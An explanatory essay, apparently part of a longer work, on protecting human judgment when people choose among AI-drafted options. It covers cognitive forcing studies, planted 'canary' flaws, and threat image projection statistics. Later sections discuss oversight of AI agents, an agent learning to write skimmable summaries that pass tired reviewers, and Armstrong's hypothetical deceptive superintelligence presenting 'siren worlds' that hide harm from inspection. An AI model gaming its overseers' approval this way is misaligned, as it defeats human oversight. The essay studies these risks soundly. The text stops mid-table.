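Most research on the protective effect starts from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which applied *cognitive forcing functions* to AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or diagnostic time-out interrupts a quick judgment and makes the doctor think again. The study tested three designs. In the commit-first "update" design, people made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In the "wait" design, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, and in the "on demand" design, it appeared only if the person clicked for it.

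For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well participants identified it.

| Outcome | No AI | AI suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
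| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, but they didn't raise overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer drafting first to a 30-second delay.

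The 27% figure also suggests that giving an answer first can commit people to it only weakly. If people in the update design started out about as accurate as the group without AI, and ended near the average for the forcing designs, over 40% of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI disagreed.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. But average preference ratings, 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the simpler ones, did not differ significantly, so participants' dislike was fairly mild.

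The benefits also varied with *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people both high and low in this trait find the right ingredient, but only those high in it got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

### When forcing fails

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* on a later experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the AI's effect on their decisions, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) also reports that forcing increased people's bias toward automated advice in some studies.

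One possible explanation is that thinking harder about a single case can't reveal this kind of bias. A recommendation to treat one patient as dangerous may look reasonable, and the unfairness appears only across many patients. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. If each person had recorded a decision before seeing the recommendation, an auditor could still have found the bias by comparing how decisions changed afterward for different groups of patients.

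That experiment also found that people's decisions stayed unbiased, even without drafting first, when the same biased system flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending an action.

### Reflecting after seeing the output

Many tools ask people to reflect after they see the AI's output. This is easier to add to an existing product, but it can't record what they thought before the output influenced them, and the evidence that it helps is weak.

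Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts with 214 people on five writing tasks. Participants read an AI's plan and the draft based on it, rated how ready the draft was, answered a prompt and then rated the draft again. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it changed or failed. Some participants answered both, and a control group clicked "Proceed" instead. Three of the five plans contained a planted error.

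People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, significantly fewer than those who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In a model that accounted for differences between people and tasks, however, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high after the assumptions prompt as in the control group. Participants rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful. Because the two analyses conflict, the study is a poor basis for adding either prompt to a product.

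Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no benefit from asking people to write. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that sometimes tried to manipulate them, such as by flattering them or favoring a brand. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other rate. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

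Another approach is to leave some of the reasoning to the person. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people found shortest paths and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, but they were least likely to accept them when they saw a full explanation.

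### Support without a recommendation

*Hypothesis-driven support* helps people examine the evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the decision to them. Because the system doesn't give an answer, it avoids anchoring people on one. For the insurance claim, it might show which policy clauses support each possible argument and let the claimant do the writing.

Benk and Miller compared this approach with recommendations in their word-theme experiment. Accuracy was similar in all five groups, but people who saw a recommendation said yes on less evidence. Tools for exploring the evidence didn't cancel this effect, since people who got them along with a recommendation lowered their threshold about as much as people who got only a recommendation. The threshold fell even further when the recommendation came with an explanation. A designer who wants to protect people's standards of evidence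 therefore probably has to withhold the recommendation, at least at first.

The effect also grew with practice. Participants judged ten sets of words with feedback and then ten without. Between the two rounds, the threshold dropped in the groups that saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not in the control group or the group with hypothesis-driven support. Every group got better at telling real themes from false ones, and the group with hypothesis-driven support improved most.

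However, decisions with that support took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation. The extra time is easier to justify when a false "yes" is much worse than a false "no", as when an investigator names a suspect.

### Who goes first

Some experiments directly compare drafting before and after seeing AI output. They support drafting first when the goal is originality, but much less so when the goal is accuracy.

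Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to save at least three ideas of their own first. People who started alone finished with ideas that overlapped less with the AI's, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.90 on a measure of shared wording, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. They also felt more ownership of the result and more confidence in their creativity. They produced more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

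Part of the lower overlap follows from the design, since these people came up with three ideas before the AI appeared and couldn't have copied those from it. Each person's ideas were also no more varied than in the other group. Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so the experiment didn't test accuracy.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that measured the accuracy of 70 doctors on difficult diagnostic cases. Both groups worked with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could use it from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then saw the AI's opinion and a comparison of it with their own, and could revise their answer.

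Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. Those who started with the AI scored 85%, not significantly higher than 82%. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than either group.

Everett and colleagues also used the doctors' first answers to trace the AI's effect case by case. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The researchers could not have learned from the final answers alone that the AI's help sometimes made an answer worse.

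In the transcripts, the AI appeared to follow the doctor's answers, although its instructions were to analyze each case independently before considering them. A person's draft can therefore anchor the AI. A letter-writing tool should generate its menu of four letters before the model receives the selector's draft, or the letters may be polished versions of what the selector already wrote. The tool could still offer to combine the draft with an AI letter afterwards.

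Putting the AI first doesn't always make people too trusting. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after seeing a first reading by either an AI or a person. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% vs. 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms at the researchers' chosen threshold. But when the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI.

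### Attachment to a first idea

Once people commit to an answer, they may defend it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats it as an open question whether an independent estimate reduces harmful reliance on AI or reinforces a mistake the accountant has already made.

*Beyond AI advice* suggests that the second danger is serious. It analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. That is not much more than the 20% of the time that people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

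People disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13%. By these figures, they ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, compared with about 62% if they had always sided with the AI. Sticking to their own judgment caused more errors than it prevented, although this would reverse with a less accurate AI.

Agreement with an AI can also mislead people. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgment. If a selector's draft cites the wrong deadline and one of the AI's letters does too, the selector may take the match as confirmation.

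*Beyond AI advice* proposes that a person and an AI each decide independently, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle any disagreement. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The method therefore makes more use of correct AI answers than advice does, but protects less against wrong ones. It also needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, which an insurer's claims department could arrange more easily than a customer writing one letter.

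### Time, token drafts and tasks people can't do alone

Drafting first takes longer. In Qin's experiment, people who began alone took about 12 minutes, compared with just under 10 for the others. Everett's doctors took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, a difference that was significant only after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure. These delays are small for work that someone would otherwise do alone, but many people use AI to avoid writing a first draft. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert who says professionals may accept such effort when the stakes are high, while users of consumer products typically abandon systems that require it.

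Others will stay but type "please reconsider" to unlock the menu. Such a token draft gives the writer no protection and spoils the measurement, because the menu will appear to have changed the whole letter. A minimum length would stop the shortest drafts but not pasted ones. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 original participants for using outside tools, even though the instructions banned other language models. In Everett's trial, six doctors failed to follow the procedure in every case, for example by not giving the AI their own answers. All six were in the group that had to answer first.

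People who can't do a task unaided gain even less from trying it first. In *Beyond AI advice*, the method based on independent judgments did worse than explained AI advice only in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, a task where people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance. A claimant who has never read an insurance policy can't write a useful first draft of the legal argument, and may become attached to the bad draft they do write.

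Answering a few questions would suit that claimant better than writing a full draft. Before showing any letters, the interface could ask what outcome they want, which facts the letter must include and how firm it should be. Most people can answer in a minute or two, and their answers preserve much of what a full draft would reveal about their taste. The claimant would still have their note that nobody inspected the kitchen when the AI offered four letters about policy wording. But the note wouldn't help them notice that one of those letters cites a deadline the policy doesn't contain.

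## The case for planting known-flawed options

Drafting first, like the other remedies so far, relies on a selector who can still tell a sound letter from a flawed one, so it does little for someone who no longer notices invented deadlines. Supporters of planted flaws think designers shouldn't assume selectors can still do this, because someone who approves AI output all day may gradually stop checking it without realizing it.

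A log of ordinary picks can't show whether selectors notice flaws, because nobody knows which options were flawed. Experts could check the options afterwards, but if one AI letter in 100 cites a false deadline, they would have to read about 3,000 letters to find 30 bad ones. Planting flaws takes much less work. A *canary option*, named after the birds miners used to detect gas, contains a flaw the designer already knows about. If selectors keep picking letters with planted false deadlines, they are probably also missing the ones the AI invents.

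### Running a canary test

Canaries suit people who choose often, such as the claims manager who picks AI-drafted replies to customers all day. A test could work like this:

1. The company lists the mistakes it most wants its managers to catch, such as a wrong deadline or a misquoted clause.
2. It takes a sound draft, inserts one of these flaws and leaves the rest alone.
3. A random number generator decides which menus contain a canary and where on the menu it appears.
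4. The system records which option the manager picks and whether they report a problem.
5. The system then reveals the flaw, blocks the flawed letter and puts the sound version in its place, so that the manager can choose again.

The block has to cover copying as well as sending, or a manager could paste the flawed letter into an email before seeing the warning. The company should also keep these picks out of its training data so that the generator doesn't learn from people's approval of flawed letters.

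*Tampered ML* (2026) used a similar sequence to check its planted flaws before testing AI models with them. Reviewers saw two designs for a machine-learning experiment side by side, one from a published paper and one with a planted flaw, and chose the sounder design or "Unclear". They then saw the flaw and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. Asking whether the flaw is valid would also be useful in a canary test, because a manager who picks a letter with a trivial "flaw" hasn't made a mistake.

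### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have tested people this way for at least two decades. *Threat image projection* inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. Security screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the fake. If it hadn't, staff search the bag. Screeners also see a message when they have missed a projected threat, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005).

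The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they detect. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. US regulators similarly require clinical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from patients.

### Why people miss rare flaws

A second purpose of projected threats is to make threats less rare. People miss more targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

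People miss rare targets mainly because they require much more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that this criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but the ability to tell targets from other items (d') did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also search less when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image.

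If the same thing happens with letters, a claims manager who has just read 200 sound ones will tend to approve the next one, however good the manager is at spotting false deadlines. But these experiments all tested visual search, and reading may be different.

Planting targets can reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding displays that all contained a T and gave feedback helped students find more of the other Ts without causing more false alarms. Adding a block of displays with feedback halfway through, half of them with a T, worked about as well. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planted targets raised the detection rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. They helped even without feedback, which suggests people were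 mainly responding to how common the targets seemed.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case. A company that can afford a second reader may therefore not need canaries to improve detection, although it would still need them to measure it.

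Caruso's group found a larger shift in the criterion when people got feedback after every image. They think this is because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. A canary system should therefore explain each planted flaw but not congratulate the manager after every sound menu.

If canaries make people more watchful, the results will overstate how watchful people are without them. A company that tests its managers with canaries for a month and then stops can't assume they will keep catching as many flaws.

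### What a hit rate says about one screener

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how many projected threats it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. It analyzes almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

They measured this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. A common minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, it should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

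r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the first six months of data, 93 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that number would raise the reliability to 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.82. A reliability of 0.9 required 357 projected threats, and about half of the screeners saw fewer than that in six months.

Reliability then fell as screeners got better at the test. Once most screeners detected over 90% of the projected threats, their scores were too similar to rank. By the last half-year, it took 189 projected threats to reach a reliability of 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, and no screener saw that many. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

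The scores did predict how well screeners performed in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle actual weapons or dummy bombs through security. Across 1,184 of these tests, a hit rate one standard deviation higher raised a screener's odds of finding the item by nearly half. But screeners found only 79% of the items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Someone who catches 90% of planted flaws may therefore not catch 90% of real ones. The scores are more useful for comparing people or following one person over time.

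### Threats that look wrong

Some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport's machines. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained artifacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems.

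This could undermine the test if screeners learn to look for artifacts instead of weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images for threats. Screeners found a threat more easily if it lay at an odd angle, but not if it seemed to pass through another object. The researchers explain that screeners notice an odd angle before they identify the object, but can only notice that one object passes through another after recognizing them as two separate objects.

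Artifacts made little difference overall. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the share of threats missed at that airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy settings mattered much more, since leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. These estimates come from existing images rather than an experiment that varied one feature at a time, but the difference is large.

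A planted deadline might similarly stand out because its date format or tone doesn't match the rest of the letter. The airport results suggest that a designer should fix such mismatches but worry more about making the flaw too easy to find, for example by putting it in the first line.

### Proposals for people who oversee AI

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that employers test people who oversee AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, by planting known errors ("canaries") in the agents' output. If an overseer missed the errors, the employer could respond with a break, a move to other work or retraining. One advantage is that this doesn't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

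They also warn that a tired overseer may quickly approve a plan because it reads well. If the company treats that approval as a success and trains on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has even less reason to look closely, and their approvals go back into training as well.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system, but they don't test this proposal. Canary results could serve as that measure. For example, a company could discard a manager's picks from a week when the manager missed most of the canaries.

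*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a similar measure for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They would plant flawed proposals from AI agents among the major decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and report the share of these that staff override. A low share would suggest that staff were approving proposals without forming their own judgment.

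In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had run or published a comparable test of human reviewers at AI companies, although Apollo had used planted failures to test the companies' AI monitors. Nobody seems to have published a test of the human reviewers since.

### How many canaries it takes

Suppose the claims manager sees 20 four-option menus, each with one canary, and picks the canary four times. That is 20%, and someone picking at random would average 25%. To see how much luck could be involved, a company can calculate a 95% interval for the manager's true rate. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

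[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of canaries picked, n is the number of canary menus and z is 1.96. For 4 picks in 20 it runs from about 8% to 42%. The manager could be careful or could be doing worse than chance, so the result can't be told apart from random picking.

The pick rate also makes managers look more careful than they are, because someone who notices nothing will still avoid the canary 75% of the time. A manager who notices a share s of the flaws and otherwise picks at random will pick the canary (1 − s)/4 of the time. A manager with a pick rate of 5% therefore notices 80% of the flaws, and one with a pick rate of 20% notices only 20%. The table applies this to three results.

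| Canary menus | Canaries picked | 95% interval for the pick rate | Implied share of flaws noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8–42% | 0–68% |
| 100 | 20 | 13–29% | 0–47% |
| 100 | 5 | 2–11% | 55–91% |

A manager who picks the planted flawed option in as few as 20 of 100 choices could be choosing at random. Picking it in only 5 of 100 rules out random choice, but the manager might still be missing almost half of the flaws.

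A short test is also likely to fail a fairly careful person. In a test of 20 menus, a manager would have to pick the canary at most once to do clearly better than chance. A manager who notices 60% of the flaws, and so picks the canary 10% of the time on average, would do that well in only 39% of such tests.

A manager who has picked no canaries so far could still pick one later, so a perfect score needs a confidence interval too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard formula to calculate how many AI drafts someone must check without finding an error before they can safely stop checking. After k tests with no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. A manager would have to avoid 59 canaries in a row to show that their pick rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

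The airport in Buser's study projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a manager who chooses from 40 menus a day would need about 86 working days, or roughly four months, to see 100 canaries. Planting canaries on 10% of menus would cut this to 25 working days, but it would also interrupt the manager four times a day and make flaws seem much more common than they are.

A company with 50 managers could instead give each of them two options with known flaws and pool the results. That would show fairly quickly whether managers using a given interface generally notice flaws, but almost nothing about any one manager. Pooling is also the only method that works for customers who write a single letter.

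The calculation assumes that a manager who misses the flaw is as likely to pick the canary as any other letter. But even a careful manager may pick the canary fairly often if it is the best-written letter, and a careless one will avoid it and seem careful if it is the worst-written. The company can correct for this by randomly showing either the flawed letter or a sound version of it. If managers pick the sound version 40% of the time and the flawed one 10% of the time, the flaw deterred three-quarters of those who would otherwise have picked that letter.

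### Why some menus must be sound

A manager who rejects every menu will never send a canary, so canaries alone won't show that this manager is useless at the job. To measure sensitivity (d'), the company also needs the false-alarm rate, which is how often the manager rejects sound menus.

Suppose two managers each report a problem on 80% of menus with a canary. The first also reports one on 10% of sound menus, for a d' of about 2.1. The second reports one on 80% of sound menus, for a d' of zero, because their reports are unrelated to whether the menu is flawed. Apollo's proposed measure also needs to be read alongside how often staff override sound proposals, because staff who override every proposal would get a perfect score.

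Ordinary AI menus can't serve as the sound menus because some contain real mistakes, and a manager who reports one of those is doing the job well. Experts therefore have to check a set of menus against the customers' policies first. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, similarly includes a copy of each paper without planted errors. Such a copy may still contain the paper's own mistakes, so it helps to check the copies too.

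Buser's group had no usable false-alarm rate because the airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags each screener had rejected, and many of those bags contained electronics that the passenger should have taken out or too much liquid. Some airports avoid this problem for checked luggage by showing complete pre-recorded images of bags with and without threats. A letter-writing tool could do the same with menus from old cases, as long as managers don't recognize them.

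### Canaries that are too easy

People tend to plant obvious mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) sorted possible errors in psychology papers into 62 categories and planted 100 errors in ten papers. Leading AI models found the errors so easily that the test could not distinguish between them. To make good errors, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a careful reviewer would notice something important was missing. A letter can likewise mislead by leaving out the customer's right to appeal, an omission that is probably harder to notice than a wrong date.

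*Auditing AI peer reviewers* deals with this by grading each planted error as subtle, clear or blatant. Reporting canary results by grade would show whether managers are catching only the blatant ones. It would also make it harder for a company to inflate its score by planting easy flaws, which companies would have a reason to do if a regulator asked only for the overall share of planted flaws that staff catch.

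Mistakes that experts have found in past AI letters are probably the best source of canaries, because they are as realistic as possible and the company knows that its generator makes them.

### Suspicion, surveillance and trust

People may behave differently if they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues expect tests of this kind to overstate how many flaws people catch in normal work. Planting canaries rarely and at random makes it harder to guess which menus contain one, but managers will still know that the company runs tests, just as airport screeners know they are tested. If that knowledge makes managers more careful with every menu, it is partly a benefit. It becomes a problem when the company uses their test scores to decide how much to trust decisions made where there are no tests.

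Buser and colleagues warn that when feedback shows that the system hasn't inserted a threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. If a manager reports a suspicious deadline that the company didn't plant, the interface should therefore show that it wasn't planted and still needs checking.

Canaries are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer may later use the results in performance reviews. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. Doing the same to managers based on 20 canaries would largely reward luck. It would also encourage managers to focus on finding planted flaws instead of writing good letters, and to warn each other about the ones they have seen. A company could avoid much of this by keeping individual scores private and reporting only group results, but it then could not help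 a manager who has stopped checking.

Staff may accept testing if they know about it in advance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said that projected threats made the work more engaging. A customer who asks for help with a refused claim, however, hasn't agreed to take a test, and may stop trusting the tool after learning that it deliberately showed them a false deadline. If the block fails, they could also lose their appeal. For a public tool, testing volunteers on made-up claims would be safer, although they would have less reason to read carefully than customers with real claims.

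### Flaws nobody thought to plant

A canary test covers only the kinds of flaw it contains. In another of Becker's experiments, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a follow-up showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often, which may explain the result.

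By analogy, a company that plants only false deadlines may train its managers to check the dates and skim the rest. Their scores would rise, but they would be as likely to miss a misquoted clause as before. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a variety of targets might help people find others in the same broad category, but they haven't tested this. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large collection of projected threats that represents the items screeners need to find. Such a collection is much easier to build for weapons than for all the flaws a letter could have.

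AI may also make mistakes that nobody would think of planting. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback optimizes output to look correct to the people judging it. If so, the flaws that remain in the generator's letters will tend to be ones that managers overlook, while the planted flaws will be ones that somebody at the company could describe. Past mistakes make realistic canaries, but they have the same limitation, because an expert was able to catch them.

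A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one. If a manager repeatedly picks letters with plainly wrong deadlines, they almost certainly aren't checking deadlines. Avoiding a hundred such letters shows that a manager checks deadlines, but they may still send a letter that gets the policy wrong in a way nobody at the company has noticed yet.

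## The case that no menu design is enough

Canaries can't test for flaws that nobody has learned to notice, and sceptics think every menu design has the same weakness. A generator that searches widely enough for options people approve of will find some whose flaws people can't see, and rearranging the menu won't reveal them.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong made this argument about a much bigger choice than an insurance letter. Suppose people ask a superintelligent AI to design possible futures for the world. They inspect each design, and if they approve one, the AI carries it out exactly. The AI is secretly evil, but its constraints force it to follow this procedure honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

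People judge the worlds by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include people's values and every method they would use to examine a world, such as summary statistics, follow-up questions and clever attempts to catch the AI deceiving them. The criteria are far simpler than a whole future world, so the AI can design a world that meets all of them but hides terrible suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong calls this a *siren world*.

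If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search for the world that best meets the criteria could find one even if no AI or person intended harm. Armstrong grants that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, because hiding misery takes extra machinery. But good worlds also have to compete with *marketing worlds*, which contain no deliberately hidden evil and whose resources all go into scoring well on inspection. One designer might fill a world with happy, independent people, and another with puppets that only look happy. The puppets will score higher on any test of happiness that both designers know about, because people who are really happy don't spend all their time demonstrating it to an observer.

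A siren letter would require someone who wanted the insurance appeal to fail, but a search for letters that people approve of is enough to produce a marketing letter. If people like letters that state a deadline confidently, the search will favor those letters whether or not the deadline appears in the policy.

The argument still applies if people add more checks, because the checks become part of the criteria. If people filter the worlds by a summary, run an automated test and then take a brief look, the search will favor worlds that pass all three. One commenter compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its data. Armstrong replied that the two are close but not the same, because the search fits the wrong target (people's approval) rather than noise.

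If Armstrong is right, varied sampling from a search for approval will produce four different marketing letters, and deliberate contrast will produce a warm marketing letter and a brisk one. Drafting first would still record what the selector wanted, but it wouldn't expose a flaw the selector can't see. A plain draft holds up best of the remedies, because it wasn't selected by a search for approval.

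### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies limit the search. One is to pick at random among all the worlds that people would call acceptable, a form of *satisficing*, or settling for good enough. Another is to take the best of a small random sample. A sample of a thousand worlds probably won't include a siren or marketing world, but it probably won't include a good one either. Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. A commenter, Lumifer, suggested examining worlds one by one and taking the first acceptable one, which Armstrong agreed was better than taking the best of a sample.

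Suppose, for illustration, that one world in 100 is acceptable and one in a million is a marketing world, which looks better on inspection than any other kind. Picking the best-looking of 1,000 random worlds yields a marketing world about 0.1% of the time, and picking the best-looking of ten million almost always does. Picking the first acceptable world yields a marketing world only 0.01% of the time, however many worlds exist, and takes about 100 inspections on average.

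Armstrong also suggests building the set of options from decisions people already know are important. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity, produce about 33 million possible futures. A set that small is unlikely to include a marketing world, and it is more likely than a set of random worlds to include an acceptable one.

For the appeal letter, a system could show one unfiltered draft at a time until the selector accepts one, instead of generating 64 and showing the four with the highest scores. Quantilization limits the search in a similar way, with a numerical guarantee. But a selector who sees one draft at a time can't make the side-by-side comparison that makes a choice informative. A menu of four unfiltered drafts allows that comparison and still keeps the search very small.

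These remedies work only if the options come from a source that nobody has optimized for approval. Tuning a generator on people's approval is already a search for outputs they will approve, and it happens before the selector sees the first draft. If tuning has made one in 20 acceptable-looking letters false, a selector who takes the first acceptable letter will get a false one 5% of the time. Armstrong recognizes this danger and allows AIs among the 25 decisions only if none of them is optimizing to pass inspection.

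Another commenter objected that nobody could carry out the thought experiment, since no computer can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve it, which would recreate the original problem without a search.

### Counting proposals

The same dispute came up over a more practical plan, set out in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. He proposed building AI just good enough to help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. People would then check its ideas. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that optimizing for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

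Paul Christiano replied that this depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognizing a good idea is much easier than having one, and he thought alignment lay somewhere between those fields and ones where everything depends on complicated judgments. Wentworth answered that checking is easy only in fields where researchers have already found exact definitions of what they study, which alignment researchers haven't. Christiano thought good definitions are also easier to recognize than to invent.

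Wentworth then made a counting argument about the set of all possible ten-page documents. Some would look like good proposals to a reviewer, and fewer would also be good. Each complicated requirement shrinks the set exponentially, so good proposals are an exponentially small share of those that look good. Another commenter had illustrated this with made-up numbers, supposing that 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of those are correct. A random promising proposal would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, and selecting harder for a promising appearance wouldn't improve those odds.

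Christiano objected that the same counting argument applies to proposals by people. It would imply that nearly everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, no matter how clever the author is. Christiano agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when reviews are short, but argued that good work soon becomes easier when reviews are long and critics are well informed.

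Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, trust the process that led to a proposal, and partly show that process to others. An AI's thinking may be so different from a human's that inventing a humanlike line of reasoning is easier for it than following one. Christiano still thought the reviewers' skill had to matter, and the two agreed they had found the source of their disagreement.

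A small example shows what the count leaves out. Suppose a million possible appeal letters look good to the selector, and only 1,000 of them are sound. If each sound letter is w times as likely to come out of the generator as each flawed one, then

share of sound letters = 1,000w / (1,000w + 999,000)

The table gives this share for three generators, before and after a check that catches 99% of flawed letters and passes every sound one.

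| How likely each sound letter is, compared with each flawed one | Sound letters before the check | Sound letters after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.1% | 9.1% |
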